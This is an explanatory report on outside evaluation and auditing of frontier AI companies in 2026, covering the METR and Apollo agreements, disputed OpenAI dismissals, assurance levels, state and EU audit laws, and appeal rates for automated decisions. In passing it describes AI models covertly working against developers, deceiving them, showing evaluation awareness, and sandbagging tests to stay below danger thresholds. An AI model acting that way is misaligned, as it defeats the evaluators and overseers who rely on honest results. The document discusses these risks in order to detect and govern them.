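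METR's *Updates* lists reviews, published on 20 October and 5 November 2026, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic risk reports without employee-level access, so comparing those with later reviews should eventually show whether the closer access leads to different conclusions.

### Three disputed dismissals

Evaluators learn a lot from staff, who can tell them which records exist and which results surprised people. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

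In a post reprinted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter, the three fired researchers urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking freely.

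OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said in a statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also said there had been a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, agreed with the letter on keeping models monitorable, and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

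Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. An outsider can't decide from this evidence who is right, because the researchers have no written record of the conversations they describe and OpenAI hasn't published the investigation it relies on.

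The case matters for outside evaluation whoever is right. An engineer at OpenAI who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure what she may tell METR, so her safest course is to say little. Companies need to stop employees from leaking secrets, but they can do that with written rules on what staff may discuss with evaluators. Such rules are more useful to someone worried about her job than a general assurance that the company welcomes criticism.

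### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Each organisation has its own task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
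- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. A second assessment will cover OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal states of models during training.

Apollo's terms are the clearest. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's announcement that six people will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will see code, training data, test results and versions of models saved during training. The saved versions help an evaluator check for evaluation awareness.

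OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company has agreed not to conceal data merely because they might be unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though the researchers can suggest names. If someone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

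Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

This rule has a sensible purpose, because the engineer could be mistaken and a published rumour could do harm. But it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony about itself. Apollo's right to report that OpenAI refused to confirm something limits this power but doesn't remove it, because readers still may not learn what the engineer said.

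Critics say the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Korbak, who called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October, a difference OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

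OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company for statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

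The critics are right about the promise, because employees don't normally need the company's permission to talk to each other about work. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI's terms are provisional, but Anthropic had allowed more a month earlier, also without standards. Mowshowitz reasonably argues that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work it wasn't forced to commission, but that the result still isn't what Altman pledged.

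OpenAI's offer looks stronger on technical evidence. The company says assessors will get some source code, training data and saved model versions, depending on what each assessment needs, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI has been more willing to show outsiders its models and data than to let them talk freely to its staff.

| Engagement | People and time | Evidence | Contact with staff | Publication |
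|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Several rounds of drafts | Full report, internal review, sample test data | Interviews with key employees | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR commented publicly on the redactions |
| METR's report on four companies, 2026 | An assessment period of one month | Best internal models, their reasoning, company information | Worked with staff at each company | No company veto, but each controlled its non-public facts |
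| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Three people, six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, but not the main model | Nine researchers in some depth | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people | Much of what risk staff see, except architecture, customer data and legal advice | Much as between colleagues | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
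| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Code, data and saved models for agreed claims | Employees whom OpenAI authorises | Confidential details removable, and special rules for what staff say |

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, which largely solves the problem that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. It is funded by donations, some from foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and by a small technical contract with the European Commission's AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

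Companies give METR free use of their models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of this credit during their six days at OpenAI. That is a large sum for three people, but it paid for analysing the evidence, not for salaries. A fixed allowance from a public fund would remove the remaining doubt about their independence. It would also help if the company couldn't cut the allowance halfway through.

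METR doesn't depend on fees, but it still depends on companies for access. A company that dislikes a report could decline to invite METR back the next year, and METR can't do this work without invitations. In its own accounts of the 2026 projects, METR now confirms first-hand the pressure that unnamed evaluators had described to Bauer-Kahan. A donor can't fix this problem, because only the company or a law can grant access.

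METR's rule against fees doesn't bind OpenAI's other assessors. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that a company has tried to buy should say so in anything it publishes about that company, as an accountant would have to.

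### Six people and a very large company

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that employee-level access means having as much to read as an employee does, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Six people who read internal reviews, incident reports and test results while also designing their own tests will leave much unread. They can still audit a few specific claims well if their report says which ones they didn't reach. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess.

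Small teams can find serious problems when the task is narrow. In another pilot in 2026, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found weaknesses.

Hiring more evaluators will be difficult. METR listed about 25 technical staff in November 2026, not counting its leaders. It was working with Anthropic and OpenAI while planning to repeat its four-company exercise. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, so it has to compete with the AI companies to hire them. Donations help METR pay them, but more funding won't quickly increase the number of people with the right experience.

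Hackers also target METR. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. These incidents are a better reason for companies to require strict security than secrecy, because evaluators who work on a company's computers, as the six at Anthropic do, need to store much less of its confidential material on their own systems.

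Relying so heavily on METR also means that if its staff share a blind spot, several of the most detailed public reports on frontier companies share it too. It would help to have a different team repeat the analysis without seeing METR's answer. The Hugging Face transcripts would suit this well because they are a fixed set of records and unreliable AI agents did much of the first analysis. OpenAI would have to give the second team access.

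## Audit standards and laws: what the texts require

METR's staff can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants them there. A law can end that dependence by requiring audits, as Illinois will for the largest frontier developers from 2028. But legislators who order an audit must also decide what the auditor may see, who pays her and what standard she applies. Brundage and colleagues proposed detailed answers in January 2026, and the laws so far adopt only some of them.

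### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company rather than a single model, because a report can be right about one model and still give a false picture of the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor checks the best-known product, while the company runs a riskier model internally or sells one customer a version with fewer safeguards.
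- The company changes the system after the audit. A new tool or a looser filter can alter what it does even if the model stays the same.
- Each part passes on its own, but the parts are dangerous together. A chatbot that refuses harmful requests may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions into a long task.
- The public product is secure, but a thief could copy the weights from the company's training servers and run the model without any protections.

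An auditor would therefore examine the company's models and the software around them, how it makes safety decisions, and its computing hardware. Checking the hardware helps her find models that the company hasn't mentioned. In a hypothetical case, a company's chips could have performed 10^27 operations in a quarter, and its records account for 95% of them. The unexplained 5% is 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold for a "frontier" model under Illinois law. The auditor could rule out a secret training run large enough to meet that threshold within the quarter, provided she trusts the records and the chip count.

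The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as chatbot addiction. The American state laws on frontier models are much narrower and deal mainly with catastrophes.

### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues want each report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor may see | What she takes on trust | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
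|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through black-box access, its written reasoning and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Most of what the company tells her, including how it trained the model | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal signals, samples of training and test records, safety documents and staff interviews, over months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | By mid-2026, with investment |
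| AAL-3, high | White-box access to every model, all relevant staff, and major decisions as the company makes them, over years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this continuously, plus surprise inspections of buildings and tests of the chips | That nobody has a completely new way of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

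At AAL-1, an auditor might report that she found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new cyberattacks. At AAL-2, she could say that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. She could catch carelessness or selective reporting, but probably not a well-organised fraud.

An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment by the company. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. At that level, several teams, chosen independently of one another, would check the same company, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power.

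Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI had several features of AAL-2, such as months of access and conversations with staff. Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack would not have been long enough for AAL-2.

The dates for the top two levels look optimistic because they depended on large investments beginning soon, and some of the tools were still at an early stage. For example, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried secure enclaves only on small systems that customers didn't use.

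Higher levels also cost more. Brundage and colleagues guess, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a frontier developer, so cost is a weak reason to stay at AAL-1.

### Accreditation, supervision and pay

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates in specialities such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do technical work on a team, but a lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole report.

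A non-profit supervisor modelled on the PCAOB, the US board that inspects financial auditors, would oversee AI auditors. It would write standards for a government to approve, have other auditors repeat some audits with the same access, and fine or disqualify auditors for serious failures. It could also pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Brundage and colleagues want its board to include outsiders, and several governments to help appoint them, so that no one government or industry controls the supervisor. PCAOB inspectors still find many poorly supported audits after two decades, so a supervisor for AI would probably improve auditing without making it dependable.

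The proposal also addresses how audits go out of date. An auditor would review slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and would examine important decisions after each release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the settings that staff can change in minutes. Each certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covers. After a significant change, the company would lose the certificate or drop to a lower grade.

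Nobody has agreed what counts as a significant change. If the threshold is too low, routine updates will keep suspending the certificate. If it is too high, a company could loosen a filter a little at a time and stay certified.

Auditors could do some monitoring without entering a data centre. The data centre could use a data diode, which is hardware that lets information travel in only one direction, to send an auditor regular confirmation that its chips were still running an audited model. Neither the auditor nor a hacker could send commands back through it. Brundage and colleagues list this method as a research priority, so a law can't yet rely on it.

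The AAL framework would ban audit fees that depend on the result, and it calls for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, it would require someone other than the auditee to pay the auditor. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to require this at AAL-2 or even AAL-1.

A limit on how much an auditor earns from any one client would help less than it does in accounting. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may count as a threat to its independence. A firm that audits only five frontier developers for equal fees gets 20% from each, which exceeds both limits. It could take on smaller AI companies, but Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI.

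They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as accounting standards already allow. This would be a strong protection at any level, because a company couldn't hide a problem simply by withholding files.

### What evaluators want and what companies offer

Evaluators have started to standardise their own contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, has published a standard, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators who follow it disclose who did the work, what it covered and any limits on access or publication. They choose their own methods, declare conflicts of interest and refuse payment that depends on their findings. METR's report on four companies was an early use of the standard. These rules make an evaluation easier to judge, but they don't define how safe a model has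 to be.

In September 2026, after several AI executives had promised to embed evaluators, more than 100 people signed an open letter with stricter terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five:

1. The evaluator is independent. No frontier AI company owns or governs it, does other significant business with it or makes payment depend on its findings.
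2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings and the terms of their access, after a time-limited check for a few kinds of sensitive information. They can also speak directly to the company's board.
4. The company can't retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding is secure even then.
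5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess the same risks, including private conversations with staff. The only exception is for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

The agreements that followed fall short of these conditions. OpenAI's control over whom Apollo may talk to conflicts with the fifth condition, and Anthropic's veto over what SecureBio publishes conflicts with the third. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to meeting them all, apart from the secrecy about model architecture.

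Some of the signatories work for organisations that would get this access, so they have an interest in asking for it. But the list also includes academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and the conditions are reasonable whoever benefits. The conditions would be more useful in a law or contract, since a company can ignore a letter.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has a much narrower view of when outside assessment is useful. It describes three uses. Outsiders can confirm a developer's work by repeating tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for instance in a classified field.

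The forum says outside assessment is especially valuable when a model is near a danger threshold or a safeguard is new. For example, if a developer reports that a model falls just below the threshold for doing AI research on its own, an outsider could repeat the tests of that ability. The forum's report doesn't cover general audits or compliance with regulations, and it treats outside assessment as something developers choose to use where appropriate.

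Concentrating on borderline results is a sensible use of scarce assessors, but it relies on the developer's own tests to identify them. If a model deliberately underperforms, as the sandbaggers in the UK auditing game did, it may score far below the threshold, and nobody will call in an outsider. A developer could reduce this risk at little expense by also sending outsiders a few randomly chosen models that it believes are safe.

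The forum also concedes that documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it performs under attack.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company is covered if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Much of the act is based on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither of those laws requires audits.

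The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the part of the act on safety frameworks and public reports. The company writes the framework itself and must follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests its models, protects the weights, manages the risks of using models internally, and sets danger thresholds, which the act doesn't specify.

Holding companies to their own frameworks rewards vague promises. Suppose one company promises 50 hours of outside red-teaming before each release and another promises "appropriate testing". If both stop after 40 hours, the first has broken its framework, but the second probably hasn't. Publishing the frameworks limits the problem somewhat, because critics can compare them and ask why the second is so weak. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, describe any significant failure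 to comply, and recommend improvements.

Under the act, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The lead auditor has to sign the report, and Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that this requirement has improved results in financial auditing. But the act doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, set a waiting period for staff who move between the two, or require back-checks. Apart from the signature requirement, these conditions are close to those under which pollution auditors in Gujarat lied.

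The act also limits the auditor's access. She can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company can make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes. The act doesn't mention testing the models or interviewing staff, so a company could argue that she is entitled to neither. An audit on those terms could miss some problems that even an AAL-1 audit would find.

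Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state also gets only a redacted copy, even if the attorney general asks for the report. Brundage and colleagues would sometimes give regulators the full version. Illinois should do the same, because nobody outside the company and its auditor can easily tell from a redacted copy whether the missing text is a trade secret or evidence of a serious failure.

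The act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor. OpenAI's disputed dismissals may already have made staff wary of talking to outsiders. Other whistleblower laws may protect staff who report to an auditor, but adding one phrase to the act would remove the doubt.

The act caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue, and the act has no penalty for an auditor who does poor work. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, a company that skips its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. Bad publicity would probably deter a well-known developer more than the fine.

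The act contains a possible solution to the payment problem. Large frontier developers have to share the state's cost of administering it, and legislators could extend that levy to pay auditors whom the state selects. This would copy two of the four changes in the Gujarat experiment. To prevent weaker federal rules from replacing the act's requirements, legislators let a company comply with a federal rule instead only if Illinois finds that the rule requires equivalent audits.

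### California: auditors first, duties later

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but they can report that none did. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups SB 53 with other laws that rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

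The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says that SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting. Under similar wording in Illinois, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

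In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing. SB 813 lets the state certify "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency. California is defining who qualifies as an auditor before it requires developers to hire one, the reverse of the order in Illinois.

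Later that month, Newsom's order sped up both laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for certification, and until 1 December 2027 to set up the registry. It also told the agency to study four possible changes to the law:

- Developers would have to let verification organisations work inside their laboratories.
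- Those organisations would check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file.
- Every frontier model would need a "kill switch", which a verification organisation would test regularly.
- Companies would have to report more cases in which they lose control of a model.

The order was a change of direction for Newsom. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

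The agency reported in November 2026, after consulting four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report goes further than the order. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its successor without human input.

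Standards set by the state would fix the biggest weakness of the Illinois law, which is that a company can pass by promising very little. But the standards will be hard to write. Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted audit criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough yet, and a rule fixed in law could be out of date within months. One solution they discuss is for the government to set the acceptable level of risk and private bodies to work out how companies can stay below it.

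These are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. Newsom has raised the possibility of a special session, but he leaves office in January 2027, so the outcome will depend largely on his successor.

### Europe, New York and the White House

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives outside evaluators a larger role than SB 53 does. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on models that pose "systemic risk". Those that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to doing their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

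New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

| Text | Who is covered | Who picks and pays the outside checker | Access and publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The company | Auditor sees necessary materials, and the company publishes a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
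| California SB 53 | Developers above the same two thresholds | No outside check required | Company publishes its framework and the extent of any outside evaluation | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that check AI systems | No duty on developers to hire one | State certification and a public registry | None for a developer that hires nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No outside audit required | Company publishes its framework | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
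| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it and provide models with systemic risk | The company | Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a European fine of 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times the highest fine for a first violation in Illinois. But the European fine is for breaking the AI Act, and a company that departs from the Code may still be able to show that it complied with the Act in another way.

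The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

All of these texts leave the choice of auditor to the company. California's certification may eventually limit the choice to qualified organisations, but a company could still look for the most lenient of them.

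### Can a company buy an audit as a shield?

Some proposals would reward audited companies with protection from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813 offered certified developers some protection against claims for injuries. This approach appeals to legislators because companies would volunteer for audits and know more clearly what the law required of them.

Critics worry that companies would pay for the protection and not care about the audit. Suppose the protection saves a company $50 million in expected damages, and both a shallow audit for $500,000 and a thorough one for $3 million would qualify. The company saves $2.5 million by choosing the shallow one, which is also less likely to uncover anything embarrassing. People harmed by the system could then lose their claim because of a shallow audit.

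Brundage and colleagues share this concern and think a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They see the strongest case for a shield when a user knowingly misuses a system in a way the company couldn't plausibly have prevented, even by following best practice. A legislature that wants to offer a shield could limit it to such cases, require at least AAL-2, and cancel the protection if the company misled its auditor.

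The Illinois act leaves all other legal duties and remedies in place, so an audited company can still face a lawsuit. This is the safer choice while audits are so new. A clean report might help a company persuade a jury that it was careful, but the injured person's lawyer can show how little the auditor examined.

Auditors also face liability risks. A frontier model could cause more harm than an audit firm may be able to pay for, and a company might sue the firm over an honest but damaging report. The firm might then refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where audits are needed most. Brundage and colleagues favour limited protection for auditors who follow established best practice. They warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable, and that risk is greatest if a legislature protects both at once.

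### Are there enough auditors?

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If a law demands more audits than good auditors can do, companies will hire bad ones. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that asking for the impossible encourages people to cut corners.

The shortage looks manageable for a law as narrow as the one in Illinois. If the law covers eight developers and each audit takes as much work as Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, which took six people four months, the audits would require 192 person-months, or 16 people working full-time for a year. METR alone has more than 16 technical staff. They already have other work, but legislators gave companies and auditors about 18 months to prepare for the first audits.

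A law that required AAL-3 audits, or covered thousands of companies that build on frontier models, would need more auditing capacity. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying academics and graduate students to work on audits part-time, and combining specialist evaluators with large accounting or law firms. They also want regular public reports on how many audits the profession can do well, so that legislators can raise the requirements as that number grows.

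The more immediate danger in Illinois is that companies will find auditors too easily. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could meet that condition with a few specialists and a team trained mainly to check documents. Illinois has no accreditation scheme to prevent this, and the public would see only a redacted report. The state could avoid the problem by accepting only auditors certified by California, if California's criteria, due in May 2027, turn out to be strict.

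The EU's exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator spares them from having to hire an incompetent one, but it also gives a company that would prefer no evaluator a reason not to search hard. The AI Office could discourage this by keeping a list of available, qualified evaluators and asking any company that claims the exception which of them it approached.

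## What happened when people challenged automated decisions

The new audit laws do little for someone whose insurer has refused to pay for an operation or whose benefits have stopped, because that person needs the decision changed. Insurers and online platforms report how often they change their decisions, and the figures cover millions of cases, though they rarely show whether software made the original decision. Official inquiries cover far fewer systems but explain much better what went wrong.

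### Treatment that insurers refused

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance, paid for largely by the US government and mostly for people over 65. Nearly every member needs the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorization, for some kinds of care. The health research organisation KFF analyses the totals that insurers report to the government.

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000) and left about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered (about 380,000).

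Appeal and reversal rates varied widely among insurers. CVS Health received appeals against 19.9% of its refusals, while Kaiser received them against only 1.6%. Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals it reconsidered, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. These totals can't show whether Centene's high reversal rate reflects careless first decisions or generous reviewers.

KFF notes that insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the data it analyses don't record which decisions involved software, so they can't show the effect of automation. They also don't show the type of treatment, although the government is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

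In a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients' families claim that a tool called nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because patients win about 90% of their appeals. The tool estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, and UnitedHealth denies that it makes coverage decisions. Even if the appeal success rate is accurate, it covers only the refusals that somebody appealed.

### Deleted posts and suspended accounts

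Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain directly to a platform that restricts their post or account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions this way in about two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

The European Commission has reached a preliminary view that Meta makes its appeals less useful by making it hard for users to add explanations or evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

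Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user chooses the body and the platform pays most of the cost, so a body has some reason to become known for siding with users. The opposite incentive corrupted auditors in Gujarat. A platform must deal with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases, according to the European Commission. The numbers then grew quickly. One body alone received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and it had decided most of these by the end of March:

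| Outcome at Appeals Centre Europe | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The same table gives three very different reversal rates. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review, but those disagreements made up 17% of all its decisions. When default decisions are included, users won 88% of the time.

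Default decisions were most common when platforms had suspended an account. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in only 35% of those it reviewed. Winning by default is therefore little evidence that a suspension was wrong, and it doesn't necessarily get the user's account back.

Winning on the merits may not change the outcome either. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares how platforms responded to User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. The final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Two of the authors work for User Rights, so the paper is partly a self-assessment. But Appeals Centre Europe had a similar experience. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from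 three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

Most of the original decisions probably involved software. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) studied 439 million decisions that eight large platforms reported over four months in 2023 and 2024, and found that the platforms had enforced the vast majority automatically. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

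Platforms have to state whether they used automation in each decision, but the statements aren't always reliable. Papaevangelou and Votta cite research showing that X reported only manual moderation in these statements while acknowledging automated tools elsewhere. The published totals for appeals don't separate automated decisions from human ones, so nobody can use them to compare how often each kind is reversed.

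### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

TikTok claims in TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025. That seems hard to square with platforms in general reversing 30% of appealed decisions, but both figures could be true. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, and their reviewers never make a mistake:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
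|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong removals that users appeal | 4,000 (50%) | 4,000 (4%) |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 9,920 (1%) | 9,900 (1.1%) |
| Reversal rate | 29% | 29% |

Platform A is 99.2% accurate, and Platform B makes more than twelve times as many mistakes. Their appeal records look almost identical because Platform B's users rarely challenge wrong removals.

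The Medicare Advantage figures allow nearly as wide a range of error rates. If every reversal corrected a mistake, between about 9% and 98% of refusals were wrong, depending on whether none or all of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. The true share could be below 9% because, as KFF points out, some requests may have lacked paperwork that the doctor supplied later.

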